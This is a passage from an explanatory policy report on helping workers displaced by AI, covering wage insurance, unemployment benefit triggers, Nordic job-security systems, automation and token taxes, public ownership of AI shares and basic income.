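| $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000, all in the first year |

If she takes the $40,000 job, the subsidy raises her income to $45,000 a year for two years. The two years begin when she starts work or when her unemployment benefit runs out, whichever comes first. If her benefit lasts six months and she needs a year to find the job, she has only eighteen months of payments left, worth $7,500. The subsidy encourages her to find work quickly because it adds to the pay from a modest job and because waiting past the end of her benefit uses up the payments.

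*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tested whether people respond to this. It followed 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which encourages some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the paper made the same comparison among workers whose TAA applications had failed.

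Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, a difference that disappeared after four. They found jobs about three months sooner, and over four years they earned $18,000 more than workers just under 50, who earned $68,630. Eligible workers were more willing to accept modest pay, but their starting pay was no lower, probably because they found work sooner and employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer.

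The government appears to have made money on wage insurance. An extra $18,000 in earnings brings in about $4,850 in tax at the rates Hyman, Kovak and Leive use elsewhere in the paper. Returning to work three months earlier also saves unemployment benefit, which averaged about $5,000 a quarter. The average recipient collected only $5,600 in wage insurance, and some eligible workers collected nothing.

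Other countries have had less success. In a Canadian experiment in five cities, randomly chosen displaced workers could claim 75 percent of the pay gap for two years, a higher rate than the American one. The effects were modest, and few workers claimed the money, largely because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Germany paid workers over 50 half the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers told a group of unemployed people about the scheme, participation hardly rose, and the estimated effects were too imprecise to be useful.

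Different rules probably explain the different results. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. The American pilot before 2009 had the same deadline, and few people received payments from it either. This is plausible evidence for the American design, but there is still only one favourable study of a scheme of this kind. When Hyman, Kovak and Leive simulated the programme with a standard model of job search, time out of work fell by only about half as much as in their data.

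Wage insurance has two limits as a response to job losses from AI. Eligible workers did not change industry more often than others, so it speeds up the return to work but does not steer people towards growing occupations. A $50,000 earnings ceiling would also exclude most displaced programmers and lawyers, while a higher one would send public money to people who were recently well paid.

### Unemployment benefits

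American unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost pay for up to 26 weeks in most states. In recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received it, because the rules exclude most people who quit, the self-employed and those with too little recent work. According to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, millions of workers whom AI may affect would get no benefits unless the law changes.

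Unemployment benefits can automatically last longer when the job market is bad. Many states have adopted a rule that adds 13 weeks when the state's average unemployment rate over three months is at least 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. If the rate reaches 8 percent, the extension is 20 weeks. Every state also has a trigger based on the share of covered workers who are drawing benefits. With automatic rules, Congress doesn't have to recognize a slump and agree on a response while people run out of money.

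The second condition would end extended benefits too early if AI led to mass unemployment. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there. For the first two years, the rate is far above its earlier level, so the extension applies. In the third year, the rate is no higher than in either of the previous two, so the extra weeks stop, although finding a job is as hard as before. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let states look back three years for this reason. The triggers would also not count displaced workers who had given up looking for work.

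Critics object that longer benefits let people put off finding a job, and there is good evidence for some delay. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated from American records of the late 1970s and early 1980s that each extra week of benefits lengthened unemployment by about a fifth of a week. After 2008, the United States extended benefits to as much as 99 weeks. Jesse Rothstein found that these extensions had raised the unemployment rate by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points by early 2011, but that much of the increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of leaving the labour force. Henry Farber, Rothstein and Robert Valletta found that when the extensions ended in 2012 and 2013, people who lost their benefits were more likely to stop looking for work, but hardly more likely to find it.

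Recipients of unemployment benefits must search for work, while people without benefits need not. Longer benefits can therefore raise the measured unemployment rate while keeping displaced workers available to employers. This helps most where the main danger is that workers leave the labour force permanently, as in Levy Yeyati's model of rapid adoption. But longer benefits don't qualify an insurance clerk for nursing, and someone who spends two years applying for jobs that no longer exist may only be postponing the decision to retrain.

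### Who gets the job when counsellors help

Job-search help is the cheapest of these policies. During the Great Recession, officials in Nevada called a random group of benefit claimants to an interview, where they checked the claimants' eligibility and advised them on finding work. These claimants drew benefits for about three weeks less than others, and the savings were several times the cost of roughly $200 per person.

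An experiment that compares coached and uncoached job seekers in the same town can overstate the benefit of coaching. Suppose 100 people are looking for work, counsellors coach 50 of them, and employers will hire 40 people either way. Without coaching, each group would get 20 jobs. With coaching, the coached group gets 24 and the other group gets 16. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a gain of eight jobs, even though the total number of people hired is still 40.

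Bruno Crépon and four colleagues (2013) designed an experiment in France to detect whether helping some job seekers displaces others. Across 235 local job markets, they randomly varied the share of unemployed young graduates who were offered intensive help from private agencies, from none to all. Eight months later, graduates who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same area who had not. But the graduates who had not been offered help were doing worse than similar people in areas where nobody got it. The advantage soon faded, and the programme had very little net benefit. Displacement was greatest in weak job markets and where graduates competed mainly with other graduates, conditions similar to those facing young Americans looking for office work in 2026.

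Workers who get help may take jobs that other job seekers would have filled, which is a serious problem when a successful small trial is scaled up. Fewer than 0.3 percent of Americans making new benefit claims were eligible for wage insurance, so those who were eligible could hardly have affected other job seekers. If every displaced worker had it, some would find a job sooner only because others had to wait longer. Coaching five people to apply for the same receptionist's job has this problem too. Training best avoids it when it prepares people for occupations with unfilled vacancies, because another qualified electrician lets an employer do work that would otherwise wait.

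### Sweden and Denmark

Swedish employers and unions run much of the help for displaced workers through job-security councils, which grew out of collective agreements. The first council, for private-sector office staff, was set up in 1974, and manual workers got theirs in 2004. Employers have traditionally paid about 0.3 percent of their wage bill to fund the councils, or $150 a year for a worker earning the equivalent of $50,000. If one worker in 50 lost a job each year, that would provide $7,500 for each worker who did.

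The councils' main advantage is speed. Swedish law requires between one and six months' notice of dismissal, depending on length of service, and an adviser can start helping a worker during that time. The adviser can arrange a short course or help with applications. ThePrint's *Why AI hasn't triggered the predicted white-collar layoffs* (2026) notes that advisers can also support someone who wants to start a business. Office workers over 40 with at least five years' service can also get a supplement to their unemployment benefit. Because the council belongs to both employers and unions, a worker does not have to prove that imports or software caused the layoff.

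In 2022 Sweden introduced a study grant for people in mid-career, as part of a deal that also gave employers more freedom to choose whom to dismiss. Adults up to their early sixties who have worked for at least eight of the past fourteen years can study full-time for up to 44 weeks on up to 80 percent of their pay, subject to a ceiling, and can borrow more. The course has to improve their position in the job market, and their job-security council can give an opinion on whether it does. Applicants do not need to have lost their jobs, so a payroll clerk who expects her work to disappear can retrain while she still has a job to return to. At first the student finance agency could not keep up with applications, and many applicants were still waiting for a decision when their courses began.

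The councils commonly report that more than 80 percent of the people they help find work within a year. That rate is impressive, but their clients mostly had steady jobs at established firms, and no experiment has tested the whole system. Career losses in shrinking occupations were not much smaller in Sweden than in the United States, so the Swedish institutions cannot have made a very large difference to the average worker in a gradually declining occupation. They may matter more after sudden layoffs, when early notice and quick advice can help more.

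Denmark relies more on the state than Sweden does. Firms can dismiss people easily, and members of unemployment funds, which are usually linked to unions, can draw benefits for two years. The benefit is up to 90 percent of former pay, but a cap makes it much less for most people. In return, the unemployed have to attend meetings and accept training or work placements, typically through municipal job centres. Danish help therefore mostly starts after the job has ended, while a Swedish adviser may have spent months with a client by then.

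In Danish experiments in 2005 and 2006, officials in two counties gave newly unemployed people early and intensive help, and participants found work faster. Pieter Gautier and colleagues later found that people in those counties who were outside the programme had found work more slowly than people elsewhere. They calculated that extending the programme nationwide would reduce overall welfare, although a conventional cost-benefit analysis favoured it.

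Another Danish study, by Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato, gives stronger evidence for long retraining. It followed workers who could no longer do physical jobs after being injured in accidents. Those who took a degree that built on their earlier trade, such as a builder who studied construction management, moved from disability benefit into full-time work and earned about 25 percent more than before the injury. The tax they paid covered the cost of the retraining several times over. But the degrees prepared manual workers for office jobs, whereas many people displaced by AI will have to leave office work for manual jobs.

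### People who never had a job to lose

Most of these policies exclude graduates who cannot find a first job, the group with the clearest losses so far. They have no former pay to insure, no work record to qualify them for unemployment benefit and no layoff to report. ThePrint suggests redesigning wage insurance for people early in their careers and rewarding firms that keep junior posts in which people learn. The second idea fits the evidence better because firms are not hiring entrants, though a subsidy would also pay many firms for trainees they would have hired anyway.

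The European Union's Youth Guarantee offers young people work or training rather than compensation. It promises everyone under 30 a job, apprenticeship, traineeship or course within four months of leaving education or becoming unemployed. Austria goes further and pays for apprenticeships in training workshops for teenagers whom no company takes on. A guarantee reduces the time young people spend without work or training, but it helps them less if it leads to a series of short courses instead of a first job.

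Year Up, an American charity, has better evidence than either. It gives people aged 18 to 24 without a degree six months of training and then a six-month internship with a large company. In an experiment with about 2,500 applicants, those offered a place later earned around $7,000 to $8,000 more a year than the others, and the gain lasted for years. The programme cost about $28,000 per person, and the companies that took interns paid more than half of it. It mainly trained students for computing, finance and customer service. Companies now need fewer beginners in such work, and they may not pay for interns they do not expect to hire.

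### Easier entry to licensed occupations

Licensing rules can keep a displaced worker out of a new occupation even after retraining. More than a fifth of American workers hold a government licence for their occupation, compared with about one in twenty in the early 1950s. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring counties across state borders and estimated that a licensing requirement reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu found that licensed workers change occupation about 24 percent less often than unlicensed workers, partly because they would have to give up a qualification that took years to earn.

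More than twenty states have agreed to recognise most occupational licences from other states since Arizona began doing so in 2019. This helps nurses who move to another state, but not an office clerk who wants to become a nurse. The clerk would benefit from shorter training where the requirements exceed what safety needs, credit for existing knowledge, and permission to earn money under supervision while qualifying. Many states require 1,000 hours or more of training for hairdressers and around 150 for emergency medical technicians, so at least some of the requirements have little to do with safety.

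Making licences easier to get has drawbacks. Patients need some assurance that a nurse is competent, and newcomers would lower the pay of people already in the occupation. Licences may also protect human work from AI. A state could keep that protection by still requiring a licensed person to do the work, while making the licence easier to get. Existing practitioners would gain from the requirement but lose from easier entry, and they usually have more influence over licensing boards than unemployed clerks do.

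### Where American policy stands in late 2026

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is still lapsed. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the department stopped investigating new applications on July 1, 2022, and serves only workers in already approved groups who had lost their jobs, or were threatened with losing them, before that date. These workers keep their right to training for life, so states must maintain the programme even in years when nobody uses it. The budget fell from $466 million in 2023 to $29 million in 2024. In the 2025 fiscal year, the department distributed $23,300 for wage insurance nationwide. The administration wants to merge services for trade-affected workers into the general workforce system.

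Twenty-nine House Democrats have proposed reviving Trade Adjustment Assistance through the Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act, introduced on March 4, 2026. The bill would let a single worker apply on behalf of a group, according to the U.S. Congress text. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists no Republican sponsors and no progress beyond the Ways and Means Committee. A bill to renew the main workforce law nearly passed in late 2024 with support from both parties. Its 2026 successor has lost that support, partly because of a plan to move adult education to the Labor Department, according to the National Association of Workforce Boards.

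Policy proposals have increased faster than laws. Brookings observes that the economic effects of AI were barely on the federal agenda before 2026. Its *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, published in August, favours targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention. In October, Robert Litan, who has proposed versions of wage insurance since the 1980s, published costs for a broader scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The same month, Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposed that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring the United States closer to Danish practice. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued in November that uncertainty about AI does not justify waiting.

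These proposals leave open whether help should go only to workers who lost their jobs to AI. Leibenluft would give all displaced workers a much better minimum level of support and add special help only for those with unusual difficulties. He thinks it would be perverse to treat someone who lost a well-paid job to AI more generously than a low-paid worker whose employer closed for another reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody yet knows which occupations will need help, so a subsidy for radiologists or beginners might go to the wrong people. But someone whose whole occupation is disappearing needs more help than someone who can do the same job for another employer. Wage insurance partly resolves the dispute, because its payments rise with the size of the pay cut and nobody has to establish the cause. Governments would still have to decide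 who qualifies for help, and for how long, among people who find no job or need a year of study first.

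## Policies that slow adoption or share its gains

A claims handler who loses her job to AI may end up poorer even if the government does everything possible to find her another one. The government could also make firms automate more slowly, or take part of the income from AI and share it out. Both policies would leave some other people worse off, so it matters what displaced workers are owed.

### What displaced workers are owed

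Suppose an insurer replaces 20 claims handlers, who cost $50,000 a year each, with an AI system that costs $300,000 a year. It saves $700,000 a year. If each handler ends up earning $9,000 a year less in another job, together they lose $180,000 a year. The insurer and its customers could make up that loss and still be $520,000 ahead, but nothing obliges them to. By a test the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, the change is an improvement even if they don't, because the winners could compensate the losers. Most claims that AI will make society richer establish only that such compensation is possible. Kaldor thought whether the winners should pay it was a political question.

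Hicks later suggested that the gains and losses would roughly even out over many such changes. That is a reasonable hope if different people lose each time. But the gains and losses would not even out for a secretary who loses a fifth of her pay at 55, or for workers in general if demand for human labour fell permanently.

Displaced workers might be owed more than other unemployed people for the same reason that the state pays for a house it demolishes to build a road: one family should not bear the cost of something that benefits everyone. But losing work to software looks more like losing customers to a better restaurant, which the law does not compensate. The claim is stronger where public policy helped cause the loss. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance partly because it was lowering tariffs itself. With AI, the comparable policy is the tax system. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and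 Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Another argument is that AI companies trained their models on text and code that workers wrote, mostly without paying them for it. But that would justify paying everyone whose work the companies used, including people who still have their jobs.

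The case for treating all job loss alike starts from need. A programmer who earned $120,000 loses her job to AI and finds another at $80,000. A shop assistant who earned $30,000 loses his job because the shop's landlord raised the rent, and he finds no other work. Neither could have prevented the loss, but a fund for victims of AI would help only the programmer. The arguments for special treatment therefore seem to be a better justification for help that grows with the size of the loss than for help that depends on its cause. They also support taxing the gains from AI, since the winners can afford to pay, but the money need not go only to people displaced by AI.

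### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework in June that ties American policy to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with much movement between jobs | Capital accounts, wage insurance, easier licensing, training grants, tax credits for retaining workers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people with no benefits left, rules on the pace of displacement |
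| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, basic income or public funds, more public jobs in work such as care |

A capital account is an investment account that the government opens for a person and pays into. Children born from 2025 to 2028 already qualify for one with $1,000 in it. Anthropic would extend the accounts to young adults and workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. It would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years but only $1,160 in three. A clerk who loses her job in 2029 would therefore get little from an account opened in 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts do not cushion job losses in the near term.

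Retention credits would pay companies that adopt AI to move their staff into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Suppose a firm with 100 workers would keep 90 without the credit, but keeps 95 when offered $5,000 for each worker retained. The government pays $475,000 to save five jobs, or $95,000 each. Paying only for workers who change roles avoids much of this waste, but an inspector then has to judge whether the work of a "claims adviser" is substantially different from that of a "claims handler". Anthropic itself warns that the credits could invite fraud and prop up unproductive firms. They also would not help people who have not been hired yet.

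At around 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others. This applies to how companies use AI, not to research into better models. Even a uniform limit on layoffs would not be enough, because a new insurer that starts with 20 employees and a great deal of AI can take customers from one with 2,000 employees without laying anybody off. The rules would also have to cover the use of AI.

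Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by strengthening the link between income and employment, which society may need to loosen. Retention credits are a likely example. Three years of credits might keep a firm's staff employed during a reorganisation, but after fifteen years the government would be paying companies to keep people in work that AI did better, while people without an employer got nothing. Wage insurance has a milder form of the same problem because it pays only those who find a job.

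Anthropic, which wrote these proposals, sells the technology, and the order of the tiers suits it. Public money pays for most of the early measures, while levies on AI use appear only in the third tier, as options the company says it is not yet ready to advocate. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, points out that Anthropic has not promised the public any of its own equity, and that a stock market listing would test how serious it is. The company has pledged $350 million to work on solutions, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*. It also accepts that AI companies should have to report how customers use their products and what happens to jobs, which would be a real concession. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it would give a government reason to introduce the levies earlier.

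### Why the unemployment rate is a poor trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and published every month. But in several projections, workers suffer severe harm while the rate barely changes.

| Projection | Unemployment | What else happens | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, fully flexible pay | 3.1% | Pay in cognitive jobs 42% lower than without AI | Below the first |
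| Economists' median forecast for 2050 if AI advances rapidly | 6% | Labour-force participation down from 62.6% to 55% | First |
| Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, main version | 11.9% | Cognitive workers lose income worth about 9% of GDP | Second |

Even the scenario in the last row does not reach the tier that deals with redistribution. It is unclear where that tier starts, because American unemployment has peaked at very different levels, including about 25 percent in 1933, 10.8 percent in 1982 and 14.8 percent in April 2020.

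The trigger could also go off for reasons unrelated to automation. Unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 because of a banking crisis. Longer unemployment benefits were the right response, but limits on automation would not have been.

Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but sets no thresholds for them. Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and participation might be better measures, because the unemployment rate reacts late and misses many of the people affected. Participation falls as a population ages, so the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work is probably a better choice. That share fell from about 80 percent in 2007 to 75 percent in late 2009. By late 2015 the unemployment rate was back to 5 percent, which would have ended a programme tied to it, but only about 77 percent of this age group had a job. The share took roughly four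 more years to return to about 80 percent. Even this measure misses people who keep working for much less pay, so a sound rule would need a wage measure too. Each added measure gives politicians more to argue about, which is a reason to set the thresholds in law beforehand.

### Taxes on automation and on AI

Models in which automation can be too fast support a temporary tax on it of 5 to 10 percent. The simplest version of this policy is to stop subsidising machines. South Korea announced a similar measure in 2017, when it reduced the tax deduction for investment in automation.

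A modest tax on AI systems stops automation that saves employers little, which displaces people for almost no gain in productivity, but it hardly slows automation that is very cheap. Suppose an AI system does a $50,000 job for $47,000. A 10 percent tax raises its cost to $51,700, so the employer keeps the worker. If the system costs $15,000, the tax adds only $1,500 and the employer still saves $33,500. To slow automation this cheap, the government would need a far higher rate or direct limits on use.

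The tax would not replace the lost revenue from wages either. If the government had collected 25 percent of the worker's pay, it loses $12,500 unless she finds another job. It gains $1,500 from the automation tax and, if the whole saving becomes profit, about $7,000 from the 21 percent corporate tax. In April 2026, OpenAI warned more generally that AI could erode the tax base for Social Security and Medicaid, and suggested higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automated labour. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of OpenAI's ideas politically implausible at the time. The top tax rate is 20 percent on capital gains and 37 percent on earnings, and Republicans have spent decades trying to lower taxes on capital. Axios added that Congress moved quickly in the crises of 2008 and 2020.

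The most direct proposal in Congress is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell (the units of text they charge for) or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The money would create public jobs in housing, infrastructure, childcare and elder care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, which would discourage firms from automating when jobs are hardest to find. But if unemployment rose because investment in AI had collapsed, the rate would increase for an industry already in a slump.

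A token tax falls equally on a hospital that uses AI to help nurses write notes and an insurer that uses it to replace claims handlers. To tax only the insurer, officials would have to establish why a firm employs fewer people. The token tax bill has this problem with open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, because a company would owe tax on its own use if the model cut its workforce costs. Firms have little reason to admit that it did. In 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a cause, and for most of the first year apparently none did. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also describes a bill that would make large employers disclose layoffs caused by AI, but this would still rely on employers' accounts of their own motives.

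Two Democratic senators have proposed other taxes. Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of former pay for 26 weeks and fund routes into work that relies on human judgment and physical presence. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* that Ron Wyden would put an excise tax on data centres and exclude them from some tax breaks. A data-centre tax is easier to enforce because data centres can't be hidden, but it could hurt the people it is meant to help. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, average wages rise if the economy can build computers and power plants easily and fall if it can't.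 A tax that made computers scarcer without reducing the number of automated tasks would push wages down.

Critics of all such taxes say, as Ricardo did in 1821, that the work will go abroad. If an American insurer pays a token tax and an Irish processing centre does not, the insurer may send its claims to Ireland. Its American claims handlers would then lose their jobs, and the government would collect nothing. Congress could reduce this risk by taxing AI services according to where the customer is, as countries do with value-added tax, though AI used within other services would be hard to detect. Some work, such as hospital reception and local legal work, is also hard to move. Exporters have a stronger objection, because their foreign rivals would not pay the tax. The fear that China will race ahead applies mainly to limits on research, and China itself limits displacement. In December 2025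 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a ruling that replacing a worker with AI did not by itself justify dismissing him.

The growth lost to a tax depends on which AI systems it prevents or delays. Delaying a system that saves 6 percent on a clerk's wages loses little output, but delaying one that finds new medicines would lose far more. This is a reason to keep the rate low or to exempt research.

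### Notice, consultation and a contract from the docks

Advance notice slows a layoff by weeks or months and costs the government almost nothing. Since 1988, American employers with at least 100 workers have had to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs and plant closures. Federal auditors found in 2003 that only about a third of employers that appeared to be covered had complied. Those that break the rule usually owe only the pay and benefits for the missing days. In Sweden, workers just old enough to qualify for longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs than slightly younger colleagues, which suggests that longer notice is worth having. But notice cannot help when a firm shrinks by not hiring.

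Consultation gives workers some influence over how a firm uses a technology. German works councils negotiate compensation when a company reorganises, and since 2021 they have had the right to an outside expert, paid for by the company, when they assess AI. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has gone further than most union leaders by saying that the government should be able to block layoffs caused by AI. Officials would then have to decide which firms were overstaffed, and a firm that couldn't dismiss people later might hire fewer now.

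A union contract can trade faster automation for a share of the savings. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American Pacific coast signed a Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with shipping and port employers. The union gave up work rules that required larger gangs than a job needed and cargo to be handled twice, and it let employers bring in any machinery they liked. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund, promised not to lay off any fully registered docker, and guaranteed those men a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their work. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 when he retired at 65, or could retire at 62 and receive the same sum in payments of $220 a month for three years.

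The agreement succeeded in compensating its members. Older men received money when they left, younger ones kept their jobs, and cargo grew so fast that the income guarantee was hardly needed. Employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years and, by a later estimate, saved several times as much, so the dockers may have accepted too little for giving up their work rules. The guarantees excluded casual workers and men with only partial registration. As with AT&T's operators, the contract protected existing workers while the number of openings for everyone else shrank.

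Dockers could win such a bargain because ships could not unload without them. Hollywood's writers had similar power in 2023, when a 148-day strike won a contract under which studios may not credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. Clerks and customer service staff seldom have unions, and only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to one. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, put stronger bargaining rights first in the AI programme it published in October 2025. If AI becomes a general substitute for labour, those rights will be worth less each year. Unions that want lasting protection would do better to bargain early for shares or pensions as well as job guarantees.

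### Shorter working hours

OpenAI has proposed trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25 percent, so workers must produce 25 percent more per hour for the firm to break even. The Danish chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, enough for a little over an hour off a week. Some firms will gain enough from AI to afford a whole day off, but they may prefer to employ fewer people.

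Governments have often cut working hours in the hope that employers would hire more people, which resembles the lump of labour fallacy. When West German unions won shorter hours from 1985, hourly pay rose to keep monthly pay the same, and the economist Jennifer Hunt found little sign that the shorter hours created jobs. The policy makes more sense if AI permanently reduces the work available, since giving everyone 30 hours of work a week may be better than giving half the population 60 and the rest none. But it cannot stop AI from lowering the value of an hour's work, so if AI can do a job for $5 an hour, somebody must subsidise the shorter week.

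### Public ownership of AI shares

If income moves from workers to shareholders, the government could make everyone a shareholder. Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill in June 2026 that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that a seven-member board would oversee the fund and that it could spend 5 percent of the shares' average value each year. Sanders estimated initial dividends of about $1,000 a person.

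Paying 340 million people $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually. If that is 5 percent of the fund, the fund must hold $6.8 trillion in shares, and the companies must be worth $13.6 trillion. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June 2026. The payments would therefore require 16 companies of that size, even before the fund spent anything on housing or schools. The fund could not sell shares to raise the money, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit.

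Smaller stakes would pay out much less. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a company valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and spending 5 percent of it a year would give each American about $6 annually. President Trump has said he likes the idea of public stakes, but Stan found no legal mechanism for them.

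The main objection is that the government would own what it regulates. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that ownership would give the government too much control and a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders wants that control so that the public can stop decisions that would eliminate many jobs. His bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one by other means. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want the government as an investor to protect themselves from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

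A fund that owned a small, non-voting share of the whole stock market would avoid much of this. It would also gain if AI's profits went to the banks and retailers that use it rather than the companies that sell it. A 21 percent corporate tax has a similar effect, since it already gives the government about a fifth of taxable profits without any share purchases. A fund's advantage is political, because people may defend a dividend paid to them personally more fiercely than a budget item. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work.

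### Basic income

A basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether they work or not. At $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults, it would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. The net cost would be lower because many people would pay the money back in tax. Somebody earning $60,000 who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. But tax rates would have to rise a good deal to recover that money, and $12,000 would still replace less than a third of a typical clerk's pay.

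In the largest American experiment, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. In the first results, they were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than a comparison group who received $50 a month, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. This reduction in work is a drawback if employers need workers, but it hardly matters if they don't, and it might even leave more work for people who want it. The experiment cannot show how wages, prices and taxes would change if everyone received the money.

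According to Roll Call, Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently lowered demand for labour, "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" would probably be necessary. Anthropic's framework suggests moving unemployment benefits gradually towards the same amount for everyone the longer people receive them. Two people who used to earn $40,000 and $120,000 might at first each receive half their old pay, then both receive $20,000 after two years. A programme like this begins as insurance and becomes an income floor only if the jobs do not return, so nobody has to settle in advance whether the job losses will last.

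### Policies for one future or for both

| Policy | If demand for labour holds up | If it falls for good |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic extension of benefits | Gives people time to find suitable work | Provides income until lasting support begins |
| Notice and consultation | Lets people search or retrain before a layoff | Softens the first years |
| Retention credits | Save some jobs, expensively | Tie income to work that employers no longer need |
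| Temporary automation tax | Spreads displacement over more years | Postpones the fall in pay and raises some revenue |
| Shorter hours for everyone | Waste scarce labour | Share the remaining work |
| Capital accounts and a broad public fund | Work as ordinary savings | Grow as income moves to capital |
| Large basic income | Costs a great deal and reduces work somewhat | Replaces wages that people can no longer earn |

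Benefits, notice and modest public savings are worth having whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Windfall Trust reports that Karen Dynan of Harvard and her co-authors proposed a similar list of "no regret" policies, which includes public purchases of shares and a limited, modernised Trade Adjustment Assistance. Shares are useful as insurance because they tend to pay most when workers lose most. Retention credits and temporary taxes make sense mainly if the optimists are right, because they assume that the labour market will eventually adjust. A large basic income or a 50 percent public stake is hard to justify unless the pessimists are right.

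Little of this is law. Kelly's and Sanders's bills had no co-sponsors in September, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reported that Wyden's data-centre plan had joined about half a dozen competing Democratic plans. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes another Wyden proposal, to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when joblessness jumps. This would help whether the main problem is labour adjustment or mass unemployment. Sen. Bennet's office promoted a similar, older bill to add weeks of benefits automatically as unemployment rises. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as exploratory, and the company is offering research grants to develop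 them. In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood said in January 2026 that people in government were discussing a basic income for workers displaced by AI, but it was not official policy.

Only some of these measures can wait for better evidence. In 2020 the American government began sending money to most households within three weeks of Congress approving it, so a basic income could start quickly if it became necessary. Benefit systems take longer to fix, and many states still run unemployment insurance on old computers that took months to deliver emergency extensions in the pandemic. Investments need decades to grow, and the public can buy shares cheaply only before investors widely expect AI to make shareholders rich.
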